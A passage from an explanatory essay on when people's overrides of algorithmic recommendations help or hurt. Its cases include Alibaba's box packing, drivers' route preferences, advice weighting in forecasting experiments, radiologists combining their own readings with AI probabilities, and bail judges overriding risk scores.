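Sun and colleagues built a "human-centric bin packing algorithm" rather than trying to make workers comply. It uses a machine-learning model to predict which packages workers are likely to move to a larger box, then assigns those packages a larger box from the start.

The reason to do this for some packages and not others is a trade-off between cardboard and time. Suppose a tight box saves 6p of cardboard when the packer uses it successfully. When she gives up on it, she loses 40 seconds, worth 20p at £18 an hour, and uses the larger box anyway. If $s$ is the chance that she switches, prescribing the tight box pays when

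$$6(1-s) > 20s,$$

or when $s$ is below about 23%. For an ordinary package with a 5% chance of a switch, the tight box is the better prescription. For one with a 30% chance, it loses nearly 2p on average. The original algorithm in effect sets $s$ to zero for every package.

Sun and colleagues tested the revised algorithm in an experiment with Alibaba that randomly assigned each order to the revised algorithm or the original one. The experiment covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages between 27 August and 9 September 2018, according to Van Mieghem and colleagues' summary. Among targeted packages, workers switched to a larger box 29.5% of the time under the original algorithm and 23.8% under the revised one. Average packing time for the targeted packages fell by 4.5%.

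Orders went to the two algorithms at random, so differences between easy and awkward orders can't explain the result. The prediction model also seems to have identified packages that workers were likely to change. Under the original algorithm, workers switched away from the recommendation on 29.5% of those packages, while deviations of any kind affected 5.8% of packages overall.

Per 1,000 targeted packages, the revised algorithm prevented 57 switches and saved the equivalent of 45 average packing times. If the whole saving came from those 57 packages, each switch must have added about 80% of the time it takes to pack an average targeted package. That is possible if packers were emptying one box and filling another. Alternatively, some of the saving may have come from packages that workers would have packed as instructed, but slowly, because the box was slightly too tight. A count of overrides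 would have missed this extra time.

Assigning a larger box in advance wastes some cardboard. Under the original algorithm, packers did not switch to a larger box on roughly 70% of targeted packages, and many of those now get a bigger box than they need. Miller reports that spending on boxes may rise but that shorter delays save more, and that the new algorithm could save Alibaba over $2.6 million a year. That estimate of potential savings was made while the paper was still under revision.

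Even with the adjustment, workers moved almost a quarter of targeted packages to a larger box. Some of the new boxes may still have been too small, or some workers may go up a size out of habit, whatever the screen shows. The switching rate alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. The revised algorithm doesn't depend on that distinction, because it predicts whether a worker will switch boxes without establishing why.

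The method is practical because it doesn't require knowing why packers switch boxes, but that is also its main weakness. If packers switch because boxes are too tight, a larger box removes a real obstacle. If they switch because they dislike careful packing, the firm is buying cardboard to accommodate the dislike. That might still cost less than the delays, but training or a clearer on-screen diagram might cost even less. Workers might also learn over time that frequent switching leads to larger boxes, and two weeks is too short to see whether they would.

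Packers in the experiment were equally free to switch under both algorithms. The result therefore supports anticipating what workers will do, but it does not show how much their freedom to switch was worth.

### Drivers who leave the planned route

Route software usually minimises travel time, distance or cost, but delivery drivers also depart from its plans for other reasons. *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (2023) lists things that expert drivers consider, including good parking spots, petrol stations, and streets that are narrow or slow.

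A plan might save four minutes of driving by sending a driver to a bakery at noon. The driver knows that the only loading bay is full at lunchtime and that she would spend seven minutes looking for somewhere else to stop. Going at ten o'clock instead adds four minutes of driving but avoids the seven-minute search, a net saving of three minutes. On a Sunday, when the bay is empty all day, the same change would lose four minutes, so her knowledge of the bay justifies the detour only when the bay would be full at noon.

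A planner could easily add the bakery's loading bay to the software, but a city has thousands of such facts, and drivers may not be able to list the ones they use. *Probability estimation and structured output prediction for learning preferences* (2022) describes drivers' knowledge of congestion, parking and fuel as tacit, and calls writing it all down an insurmountable task. It also cites earlier findings that drivers tend to follow routes they use often, which are not necessarily shorter or quicker. Drivers may choose these routes because of what they have learned about parking over the years, or just out of habit.

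Amazon's drivers often depart from the routes that its software computes. In 2021 the company ran a research challenge with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which entrants had to build software that learned to route like an expert driver. *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022) describes the data the software learned from, which were sequences of stops that experienced drivers had followed. The organisers hoped this would make deliveries safer and more efficient, and drivers more satisfied.

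One approach was to learn from past routes at the level of neighbourhoods. *Learn Global and Optimize Local* (2021) divides an area into zones, learns the order in which drivers tend to visit them, and requires the driver to finish all the stops in one zone before moving to the next. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) keeps travel time in the objective and adds measures of how much a new route differs from past ones, such as in the general direction in which drivers worked through an area. Like the revised packing algorithm, both methods adjust the plan in advance to what workers are likely to do.

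*Learn Global and Optimize Local* acknowledges that a driver's sequence of zones may reflect information at ground level, navigation, "or merely a preference", but tries to learn the sequence anyway. A program can therefore imitate drivers very closely without anyone having shown that their routes were better than the recommended ones. Showing that would require sending comparable vans out on both kinds of route and timing them, including the minutes spent parking.

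Checking whether a pattern repeats across drivers helps somewhat to distinguish constraints from preferences. A street too narrow for the van affects every driver, whereas a preference for lunch by the river is probably one person's. But some preferences are widely shared, and if most drivers like to finish near the depot, that pattern will look just like a constraint in the data.

### Rosters and timetables

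Shops also use software to forecast how busy they will be and to draw up staff rosters from the forecast. Kwon, Raman and Tamayo studied this use of software in *Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions* (2022) and, in a chapter of Kwon's dissertation, *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores* (2024), examined how managers can raise a store's labour productivity by overriding such a tool. A manager who changes a roster may be correcting the forecast, the schedule or both.

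The schedule alone gives a manager plenty of reasons to override the algorithm. If the software schedules a cashier for 6:00 a.m. but the first bus the cashier can take arrives at 6:40, nobody will work the first forty minutes of the shift, even if the forecast of early customers is perfect.

Changing people's hours every week to follow demand also does less visible harm. In another chapter of the dissertation, Kwon and Raman study how inconsistent schedules can make workers late or absent more often. They argue that such schedules may help managers match staff to customers while harming employees' well-being and performance. A tool that considers only how well staffing matches demand will recommend too much variation.

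Suppose the software's roster has 60 shifts and matches demand well enough to earn £200 more than a steady roster, provided everyone turns up. If the irregular hours raise the chance of a missed shift from 3% to 8%, the shop can expect three more absences. At £80 each, these cost £240, so the steady roster comes out £40 ahead. With only two extra absences, the software's roster would be £40 ahead. A manager who says that staff hate irregular hours is describing a real cost, but she needs a rough idea of its size before she rewrites the roster. She should also check whether moving a few of the worst shifts would be enough.

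San Francisco's school district faced a larger version of this problem when it redesigned its start times. It had to balance transport costs against policy constraints and the preferences of the people affected. The *Management Science* introduction describes a system by Lian and colleagues (2025) that let policymakers explore thousands of near-optimal timetables instead of giving them only one. The resulting schedule saved $5 million a year and improved satisfaction among the people affected.

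This arrangement suits constraints that people cannot list in advance but recognise when a proposal breaks them. It also shows how much it costs to respect an objection. If parents would refuse a start time in the best timetable, and the next one avoids it but costs $100,000 more, then $100,000 is the cost of respecting their objection. The cold-store manager could use the same help. If a screen had shown her £600 for one delivery of 300 bottles and £810 for two, she could still have rejected the original order, but would have found it much harder to settle for the wrong replacement.

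## How far to depart from a prediction

The second premise of an informed override was that the person can judge which way her knowledge should move the prediction, and roughly how far. The cold-store manager could measure her problem by counting the bottles that would fit. The effect of a festival is harder to measure. A manager who hears about one has to decide how many bottles to add to the forecast of 120, and she could even get the direction wrong. If the organisers have booked a dozen drinks stalls, the crowd and her regular customers may buy their lemonade there, so sales could fall below 120.

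How rough can that judgement be? Let $v$ again be the impact of her private information and let $u$ be the number of bottles she adds. If she follows the algorithm, the average squared error is $v^2$ plus the noise that nobody could foresee. If she adds $u$, it is $(v-u)^2$ plus the same noise. The override therefore reduces the squared error by

$$v^2-(v-u)^2 = u(2v-u).$$

An adjustment $u$ improves the forecast when it has the same sign as $v$, the change the private information justifies, and is less than twice its size. If the festival will raise demand by 60 bottles, adding 30 and adding 90 improve the forecast equally. Adding 120 leaves the error the same size, and adding 150 makes it larger. An adjustment can therefore be far off and still help when the private information matters a lot. When the information justifies adding only three bottles, adding ten makes the forecast worse.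 Someone who always makes adjustments of about the same size will therefore do harm when the private information matters little.

She should also allow for her own uncertainty. If she thinks the festival is equally likely to have its full effect or none, adding 30 bottles minimises the expected squared error. A record of her past guesses would help her decide how much to adjust. Suppose the true effects of the events she hears about average zero with a standard deviation of 30 bottles, and her guesses miss those effects by a standard deviation of 30. The best policy is then to make half the change she has in mind, because $30^2/(30^2+30^2) = 0.5$.

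### Splitting the difference

People often do something simpler. They form a forecast of their own, look at the algorithm's, and settle somewhere between the two. This is advice weighting:

$$\text{final} = \lambda \times \text{algorithm} + (1-\lambda)\times\text{own estimate}.$$

The weight on the algorithm, $\lambda$, is 0 for someone who ignores the algorithm and 1 for someone who adopts its prediction.

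Advice weighting works well when the manager and the model use the same facts and their errors are independent. Suppose the standard deviation of the errors is 25 bottles for her and 20 for the model. The best weight on the model is then $25^2/(25^2+20^2)$, or about 0.61, and the weighted average of the two forecasts has a typical error of about 16 bottles, which is smaller than either forecast's alone. She also has no reason to change the weight from one product to the next.

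The trouble starts when she has private information about some products and not others. Naive advice weighting means giving the algorithm the same weight in every case regardless. The experiments in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* used an equation that makes it easy to see what goes wrong:

$$Y = 131 + 1.6 \times \text{public} + 0.75 \times \text{private}.$$

The algorithm uses only the public feature. When that feature is 50, it predicts 131 + 80 = 211. Suppose a participant's own estimate is 250 and she gives the algorithm a weight of 0.35. Her final answer is 0.35 × 211 + 0.65 × 250 = 236.35. Whether that is too high or too low depends on the private feature, as two imaginary products show:

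| | Private feature = 100 | Private feature = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's prediction | 211 | 211 |
| Her own estimate | 250 | 250 |
| Her final answer | 236.35 | 236.35 |
| Expected outcome | 286 | 214 |
| Error of her final answer | 49.65 too low | 22.35 too high |
| Error of the algorithm alone | 75 too low | 3 too low |

She follows the algorithm too closely on the first product, where she knows something important, and not closely enough on the second. A weight of about 0.92 on the algorithm would have given her the right answer for the second product. No weight between 0 and 1 would have worked for the first, because the answer is 286 and every weighted average of 211 and 250 lies between those two numbers. She would have needed a weight of about −0.92, which means moving away from the algorithm's prediction, even though the algorithm handled the public feature perfectly.

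The best answer can lie outside the interval because her estimate of 250 may combine useful private information with a mistake. Suppose she knows that a private feature of 100 is worth 75 units. Then she must have underestimated the rest by 36, since 211 + 75 − 36 = 250. Averaging keeps 65% of both the useful 75 and the mistake, because a single weight can't separate them. She would do better to drop her own view of the public feature, start from 211 and add 75, which gives 286.

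The table also shows why a general appeal to trust the algorithm may achieve little. If the firm persuades her to raise the weight to 0.6, her final answer falls to 226.6. Her error on the second product shrinks from 22.35 to 12.6, but her error on the first grows from 49.65 to 59.4. Her average error over the two products stays at 36 units, although a manager who tracked only adherence would record an improvement.

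### Forecasting twenty products

The first experiment in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* tested whether people behave this way. The 359 online participants, in three conditions, could see the algorithm's predictions as they forecast demand for 20 products. Because demand came from a known equation, the researchers could calculate the right forecast for each product and how far it should depart from the algorithm's prediction. A shop can't do this because it sees only one week's actual sales, not the average over all the weeks that might have happened.

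Participants tended to put a constant weight on the algorithm's prediction. They stayed too close to it when their private information was valuable and strayed too far when it wasn't, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. Algorithm aversion alone would have led them to put too little weight on the algorithm in every case. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* treats the finding as an explanation of why overrides so often make predictions worse even though the people who make them sometimes know something useful.

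The second experiment, with 521 participants, compared two things a firm might disclose about its algorithm. Telling participants which feature the algorithm used cut their prediction error by 25%, while telling them the size of its training set did not reduce it significantly.

Telling employees which features an algorithm uses is known as feature transparency. It doesn't require anyone to explain how the algorithm works inside, so a firm can offer it for software that is otherwise a black box. An employee who learns that the algorithm uses only the public feature can work out which products call for a departure from its prediction. Learning that it trained on a lot of data doesn't help with this, because that is a reason to give its predictions more weight for all twenty products equally. The manager who heard the rain forecast on the radio didn't know which features the algorithm used.

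People who see a list of the algorithm's inputs can still average its prediction with their own. The third experiment, in the version of the study published in 2025, tried to stop people from averaging and have them use only their private information to decide how far to depart from the prediction. Prediction error fell by 34%. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* applies the same idea and considers asking people for an adjustment instead of a complete forecast.

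The 25% and 34% reductions in error come from separate experiments, so subtracting one from the other does not give the extra benefit of the third method. A 25% reduction would undo an increase in error of about 33%, and a 34% reduction would undo one of about 52%. Both increases fall within the range attributed to naive weighting in the first experiment.

The festival manager's discount for uncertainty differs from advice weighting, although both move a forecast only part of the way to the number the person has in mind. She scaled down the effect of one fact, and when she had no such fact she left the forecast alone. Advice weighting scales down the whole gap between two forecasts, and since there is nearly always a gap, it changes nearly every forecast.

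### What a two-feature task can show about experienced staff

An online participant who has just learned about an invented product is very different from a manager who has run the same shop for ten years. The task also removes much of the difficulty of using private information, because participants receive the private feature as a number and its effect is the same 0.75 units each time. A shop manager has to notice the council's letter, realise that the road closure matters for lemonade sales, and estimate its effect in bottles. If people misjudge how far to depart from a prediction when the private information is already a number, they are unlikely to judge it well when they hear the information as gossip.

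However, the manager with the letter could go by earlier closures, so she didn't need to average anything. Experience might consist largely of knowing how far to adjust in cases like hers. An experiment with unfamiliar products gives participants little chance to build up this knowledge, so it may exaggerate how often experienced staff resort to averaging. Experience helps less when feedback is poor, such as when a manager's till doesn't record the sales she missed.

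Feature transparency would probably have a smaller effect in a shop than the 25% found in the experiment. The experiment had only two features, so naming the one the algorithm used showed participants exactly which information it lacked. Replenishment software may have dozens of inputs, and a name like "local events" does not tell the manager whether the data include a festival on the shop's street. Naming the inputs is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort.

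The experiments are therefore better evidence about the kind of mistake people make than about its size. They show that people can hold useful private information, see a good prediction, and still combine the two badly. Most of the evidence on whether professionals do the same comes from radiology, which involves a difficulty that the two-feature task leaves out. In that task, the private feature contained only information the model lacked, whereas a doctor's impression of a patient usually also includes information the model already has.

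### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a hospital's model puts a patient's risk of a serious infection at 20%. A nurse notices that the patient has become confused. Confusion is six times as common among patients with the infection as among those without it, so her observation has a likelihood ratio of six.

To combine the two, she can convert the 20% to odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, multiply by six to get 1.5, and convert back to a probability of 1.5/2.5 = 60%. This calculation is correct if the model's data contain no information about what she saw. But confusion often comes with fever and low blood pressure, and the data may include both. In that case, the 20% already reflects some of the evidence in her observation.

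If the model already includes a share $r$ of that evidence, measured in logarithms, she should multiply the odds by $6^{1-r}$ instead of 6. If it includes half, the multiplier is $\sqrt 6$, or about 2.45, which raises the odds to 0.61 and the probability to 38%. If the hospital starts treatment at 50%, a nurse who counts the shared half twice gets 60% and treats a patient she should only have watched. If none of her evidence is new, the probability stays at 20%, even if the patient looks alarming.

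Agreement between a person and a model can mislead in the same way. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each catch 70% of cases and each wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one, considered alone, means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag the same patient and their evidence is independent, the chance rises to 83.1%. But if both respond to the same shadow on a scan and always flag the same people, the chance is still 6.5%.

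Real cases lie between these extremes, and Amin and colleagues analyze them in the rest of their paper. They start from an equation for the benefit of showing someone an AI's output. The benefit equals the improvement that a perfect reasoner with the same knowledge could get from the output, minus a penalty for how far the person's decisions stray from the perfect reasoner's. The equation holds for squared error and a family of similar measures. When the penalty exceeds the improvement, the person would have done better without seeing the AI's output.

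They then imagine that everything one could learn about the outcome comes as a large pool of small clues, all equally noisy. The person has seen some of the clues and the AI has seen others, and each reports the average of its own. The overlap $r$ is now the share of the AI's clues that the person has already seen. Someone who neglects this overlap treats all of the AI's clues as new. Her expected squared error is

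$$\frac{1}{T}+\frac{2r\tau_A}{T^2}, \qquad T=\tau_0+\tau_H+\tau_A,$$

where $\tau_H$ and $\tau_A$ are the precision of the person's evidence and the AI's, and $\tau_0$ is the precision of what everybody knew beforehand. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a higher figure means better evidence. The first term is the error she would have if no clues overlapped. The second is what the overlap costs her.

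With $\tau_0 = \tau_H = 1$ and an overlap of two thirds, the equations give the following expected squared errors, where lower is better.

| Precision of the AI | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI, ignoring the overlap | Person with AI, allowing for the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| 1.2 | 0.455 | 0.500 | 0.469 | 0.438 |

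In the top row, the person does slightly worse with the AI than without it, even though its output contains real information. In the middle row, the two together do better than either alone, despite her mistake. In the bottom row, the AI is good enough that her mistake hurts more than her extra knowledge helps, so the AI alone would beat her. A person who allowed for the overlap when combining her knowledge with the AI's output would do best in every row, because that knowledge is useful in all three.

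When the AI is weak, each clue that the person hasn't seen improves her estimate by about as much as each repeated clue worsens it. If fewer than half of the AI's clues are repeats, seeing its output always helps her. If more than half are repeats, the output helps only when the AI's precision exceeds $(\tau_0+\tau_H)(2r-1)$, which is about 0.67 in the example. If more than 75% of the AI's clues in the example were repeats, a person who ignored the overlap would never do better than both alternatives, however strong the AI was.

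A better model does not necessarily overlap less with what staff already know. According to Amin and colleagues, a stronger AI draws more clues from the same accessible pool, so it picks up clues that doctors already have and clues that they don't in roughly the same proportion as before. The overlap changes when the pool does, for instance when the hospital adds a sensor, or when doctors shift their attention to something the AI has no data on. A nurse who learned how far to adjust last year's model may therefore still judge correctly what is new in her observations, provided the new version uses the same records.

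The model is stylised, since evidence doesn't come in equal, countable pieces and a nurse can't look up her $r$. Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real settings to future work. But before adjusting a prediction, an employee can ask how much of what they have noticed would also show up in the algorithm's data. Even a crude answer such as "about half" moves the nurse from 60% to 38%.

### Radiologists and the AI's probabilities

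The earlier evidence that professionals make this mistake comes from the radiology experiment cited above. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a sample of 324 past patients. For each patient, they used a slider to estimate how likely various conditions were, and recommended whether to treat or follow up.

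Every radiologist saw the X-ray. The experiment varied whether they also saw an AI's probabilities and whether they saw the clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). The AI was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and used only the image, so the clinical history was private information. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate its value with a cloudy patch on an X-ray, which could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough points to pus from pneumonia, while the absence of a cough makes cancer more likely.

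The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw these predictions, they moved their own probability estimates towards them, but the average quality of their assessments did not improve. Showing them the clinical history did improve it. The AI's predictions improved assessments when the AI was very confident and made them worse when it was unsure. They also helped radiologists who were uncertain themselves and harmed the assessments of those who were confident.

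To find out why, the researchers needed to compare the same radiologist's assessments of the same patient with and without the AI. In one version of the experiment, radiologists therefore assessed sixty patients under all four combinations of information, with at least two weeks before they saw the same patient again. Their answers shifted towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had only seen it in an earlier session, so they do not seem to have remembered it.

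The analysis describes a radiologist's final judgement with an equation in log odds:

$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b\,\log(\text{AI's likelihood ratio}) + d\,\log(\text{own odds}).$$

A perfect reasoner has $b = d = 1$ and uses the likelihood ratio that the AI's output has *given what she has already seen*. An imperfect reasoner may underweight the AI relative to her own view, so that $b$ is smaller than $d$. She may also use the AI's likelihood ratio as if she had not looked at the X-ray herself, which is double counting. The model that best fitted the data included both errors.

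Double counting shared evidence and giving the AI too little weight can partly cancel each other out. In an invented example, a radiologist judges on her own that a patient has a 30% chance of pneumonia. The AI's output has a likelihood ratio of 4 taken alone, but only 1.5 after allowing for a shadow that both have seen. The correct probability is therefore 39%, but if she double counts the shadow, she gets 63%. If she also halves the AI's weight on the log-odds scale, she multiplies her odds by $\sqrt4 = 2$ and gets 46%, which is fairly close to 39%. But if the AI has instead detected a faint pattern she missed, and its evidence is all new, the full ratio of 4 is right and the correct probability is 63%. She still gets 46%, because there is no double counting to offset the low weight she gives the AI.

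Telling her to trust the AI more would help in the second case and hurt in the first, which is another form of the constant-weight problem. This also fits the paper's theoretical result that if radiologists only underweighted the AI, seeing its prediction would always improve their assessments, though by less than it could. Seeing the prediction can make their assessments worse only if they double count information.

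People give an AI too little weight more because they are overconfident in their own evidence than because they doubt the AI, according to later work by Agarwal and Moehring (2025). This counts against the second premise, since someone who overrates her evidence will also overestimate how far it should move the prediction.

The experiment is also a useful check on feature transparency. The radiologists learned from the instructions that the algorithm used only the chest X-ray, and they saw fifty examples of its output, but they still treated its predictions as independent of their own reading. They could tell from the disclosure that the AI lacked the clinical history, but not how much of what they saw in the image it had also detected. In the two-feature task, a participant could clearly separate the algorithm's information from her own, but a radiologist's impression of an X-ray mixes information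 the algorithm also has with information it lacks.

Agarwal and colleagues scored the assessments against the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test. The specialists had read the clinical history, and if they gave it too much weight, the experiment would overstate the history's value. But the results held under several other ways of constructing the benchmark, and the finding about double counting depends on how judgements changed when radiologists saw the AI's predictions. The radiologists were also reading past cases for research, and this AI was new to them, although about 60% had used others. They might have learned its tendencies with time.

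*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* found that radiologists reading chest X-rays gave the AI too little weight overall. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, also a study of chest X-ray readings, found that radiologists stayed too close to the AI's predictions in the cases where the patient's clinical history was most valuable. Without the AI, the history moved their assessments closer to a fully informed benchmark, most of all in those cases. When they saw the AI's predictions alongside the history, their assessments in those same cases moved further from the benchmark.

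Some loss of this kind is rational, because the clinical history adds less once an AI has improved the reading of the image. But the history lost about 2.6 times as much value as this would justify. If a perfect reasoner's benefit from the history fell from 10 points to 7 when the AI was introduced, a loss 2.6 times as large would leave only about 2. All but the most skilled groups of radiologists showed the effect. They engaged less with the history and kept their assessments closer to the AI's number, though they didn't slack off.

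The two findings are compatible. People can put too little weight on the prediction on average and still put too much on it where private information is valuable, and participants in the forecasting experiment made both errors. The second radiology study adds a possible reason for relying too much on the prediction. In the forecasting task the private feature was on the screen, whereas a radiologist has to read the notes to find what the AI lacks, and seeing a plausible number may make her less inclined to look. A firm could try asking staff to record what they know before showing them the prediction, though the study does not establish that this would work.

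Evidence from ordinary practice is harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked how radiologists used an AI to diagnose pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. After radiologists overrode the AI to diagnose a clot, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot in 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days. Some of those overrides may have been false alarms in which radiologists made too much of a faint sign. But treatment can clear a clot within a month, and doctors choose which patients to scan again, so a clean second scan doesn't prove that the first diagnosis was wrong.

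## Telling informed overrides from mistakes, distrust and other motives

When a radiologist overrides an AI and diagnoses a clot, the hospital records the override but not her reason. She may have read something in the patient's notes that suggested a clot, or she may be nervous after missing one last week. The third premise of an informed override was that people act on their private information and not on another motive. Checking that premise requires inferring people's motives from their decisions.

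Asking an employee why she overrode the algorithm is of limited use. Private information is usually missing from the records a reviewer would consult, so the reviewer can't easily tell whether it is real or imagined. People can also be honest but wrong about their own reasons. One good result is weak evidence that an override was informed, because a supermarket manager who orders extra lemonade for a festival may sell out because of the weather.

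Overrides are more revealing in bulk. Suppose the manager often orders thirteen cases when the software recommends eight. Different reasons would leave different patterns over a year:

| Reason for the larger orders | Pattern over a year |
|---|---|
| Private information | Her orders match demand better than the recommended ones would have |
| Error | Her orders match demand no better, or worse |
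| Algorithm aversion | She keeps changing orders even after seeing that the software does better |
| A different goal | Her changes lean one way, such as always upwards to avoid empty shelves |
| Habit | Her orders resemble those she placed before the software arrived |
| Overreaction to a recent event | Her changes cluster after a bad week and then fade |

Different motives can produce overlapping patterns of overrides, and an employee may have several motives at once. Mistakes can include naive advice weighting, in which someone has good information but uses it badly. Fear of blame can also motivate overrides, or discourage them. Albright (2025) found that lenient recommendations made bail judges more lenient, perhaps because the judges expected less blame for mistakes.

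### Comparing a judge with the algorithm at the same release rate

Bail decisions are useful for separating these reasons because the law can give judges a single goal. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025) examines a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States where judges may consider only whether a defendant, if released, would miss a court date or be arrested for a new offence before the case ends. The study calls either event misconduct.

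An algorithm gives each defendant a score from 1 to 6 for each of two kinds of misconduct. It recommends detaining anyone with the top score for new offences, about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

A judge might override the algorithm because she disagrees about who is risky, or because she accepts its ranking but would tolerate more or less risk than its designers. She is claiming to predict better than the algorithm only in the first case. A simple comparison of misconduct rates doesn't separate the two reasons, since a judge who releases more people will usually release riskier ones.

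Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and 14 of them offend or fail to appear, a misconduct rate of 20%. If the court had instead released the 70 defendants with the lowest risk scores, 11 would have offended or failed to appear, a rate of 15.7%. Both policies release the same number of people, so the three extra cases arise because the judge ranked the defendants' risk less accurately than the algorithm did, not because she was more lenient.

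Had she used the algorithm's ranking and simply stopped at 70 where its designers would have stopped at 84, she would have released the same 70 people and had the same 11 cases of misconduct. In symbols, the effect of judge $j$'s discretion is

$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)},$$

where $M_j$ is the misconduct rate among the people she releases and $M_{s(j)}$ is the rate among those the algorithm would release with its cutoff set to match her release rate. In the example, $\Delta_j$ is 4.3 percentage points. A judge with useful private information and the skill to apply it would have a negative $\Delta_j$.

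### The defendants whose outcomes nobody saw

The figure of 11 is much harder to obtain than the 14. Suppose that the judge released 58 of the algorithm's 70 lowest-risk defendants and detained the other 12. Court records show that eight of the 58 offended or failed to appear, but not what the other 12 would have done, because they were in jail. If none would have offended or failed to appear, the algorithm's total is eight, and if all would have, it is 20. The judge's 14 falls between the two, so the records alone can't establish whether the judge or the algorithm did better.

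The real data had the same problem. When Angelova and colleagues filled in the missing outcomes with best-case and worst-case assumptions, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

The judge may have detained the twelve defendants because she knew of something the scores leave out, such as a threat to a witness. In that case, they were riskier than their scores indicated. Assuming that they would have behaved like released defendants with the same scores would rule out the possibility that the judge had useful private information from the start of the test.

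The study avoids this problem by using the nearly random assignment of defendants to judges. The court runs day and night, and about 60 judges staff it in rotation, so which judge a defendant meets is largely a matter of chance. Judges therefore see similar defendants, on average, but release different shares of them. If one judge releases all the low-scoring defendants she sees, her cases show how often low-scoring defendants in general commit misconduct, including those whom a stricter judge would have detained.

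Where no judge releases everyone, the researchers extrapolate from the release rates judges do have. Suppose judges who release 80% of low-scoring defendants see a misconduct rate of 14.3% among those released, and judges who release 90% see 15.0%. A straight line through those points reaches 15.7%, or 11 out of 70, at a release rate of 100%. Repeating this for different score cutoffs gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at every judge's release rate.

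Given the figure of 11, the judge's overrides in the example amount to a swap. She detained twelve low-scoring people, three of whom would have offended or missed court, and released twelve higher-scoring people, six of whom did. She was right that the people she detained were riskier than most people with low scores, but those she released in their place were even riskier.

### What the judges' overrides achieved

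The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. At the judges' existing release rates, their overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better.

Nearly 70% of judges did no better than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. Angelova and colleagues estimate that random release would produce a misconduct rate of 14.7%, the average for all defendants. The rate among the people judges actually released was 15.9%. Releasing everyone would therefore have lowered the misconduct rate but raised the total from 132 to roughly 147 cases per 1,000 defendants.

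These shares are imprecise. The standard error is about six points on the 90% and 14 points on the 70%. The 10% who beat the algorithm might be a dozen judges or hardly any. However, the differences between judges do seem to be real rather than luck, because they persisted. Judges whose early record suggested a misconduct rate one point further above the algorithm's had, on average, a rate 0.69 points further above it in the second half of the period.

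One of the method's two main assumptions is that the extended lines give the right misconduct rates. The researchers tried several other ways of drawing the lines, including one that stops at the most lenient judge and assumes that either none or all of the defendants that judge detained would have committed misconduct. With each one, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

The other assumption is that judges pursue the goal the law sets. A judge who cares mainly about violence and little about missed court dates might look unskilled when she is pursuing a different aim. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for missed court dates, new arrests, and arrests for violence, and got similar results. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The weaker judges also don't seem to have given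 up accuracy for racial fairness, because judges who did better on one tended to do better on the other.

These checks can't rule out every other aim. A judge who knowingly releases a riskier defendant because he looks after a sick parent has not mispredicted his risk, but the method counts the release against her. Under this city's law she should not have considered the parent, so her override did fail by the legal standard. The same analysis would be harder to apply to sentencing, where the law allows several aims at once.

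### What the better judges seem to have known

To find out what set the better judges apart, Angelova and colleagues split the 62 into two groups. They labelled judges "low-skill" if there was at least a 90% probability that they did worse than the algorithm, and "high-skill" otherwise. The high-skill group is therefore broader than the 10% who beat the algorithm. The group averages imply that it handled about a fifth of the cases. High-skill judges lowered misconduct by 1.5 points relative to the algorithm, while low-skill judges raised it by 3.5. Because the grouping depends on the same outcomes, good luck may account for part of the 1.5-point reduction.

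The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores, and for defendants with similar records. They also did not differ in years of experience, party or legal training. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but the researchers found no clear explanation for the variation in skill.

In the most informative step, the researchers trained software to predict whom the high-skill and low-skill judges would release, modeling each group separately and using only the facts that the risk algorithm also had. They then estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the judges had always followed their group's usual pattern. The estimate was almost the same for both groups, and slightly higher than under the algorithm. Departures from the usual pattern improved the high-skill judges' results and worsened the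 low-skill judges' results.

A judge departs from her usual pattern when she responds to something outside the algorithm's data, or when her decisions vary for no good reason. The benefit of the outside information apparently exceeded the harm from arbitrary variation only for the high-skill judges. The low-skill judges raised misconduct by 3.5 points, and consistent misuse of the algorithm's own inputs explains only about 0.7 points of that.

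Much of the private information in this court is written down, so the researchers could read it. Judges usually decide from a written report before the hearing, which generally takes less than five minutes. The report includes facts that the algorithm ignores, such as the details of the charge, whether the defendant has a telephone, and an official's notes about threats or mental illness. The low-skill judges were less willing than the high-skill judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicts misconduct well. They were also more willing to release people whose reports noted aggravating factors, which do predict misconduct.

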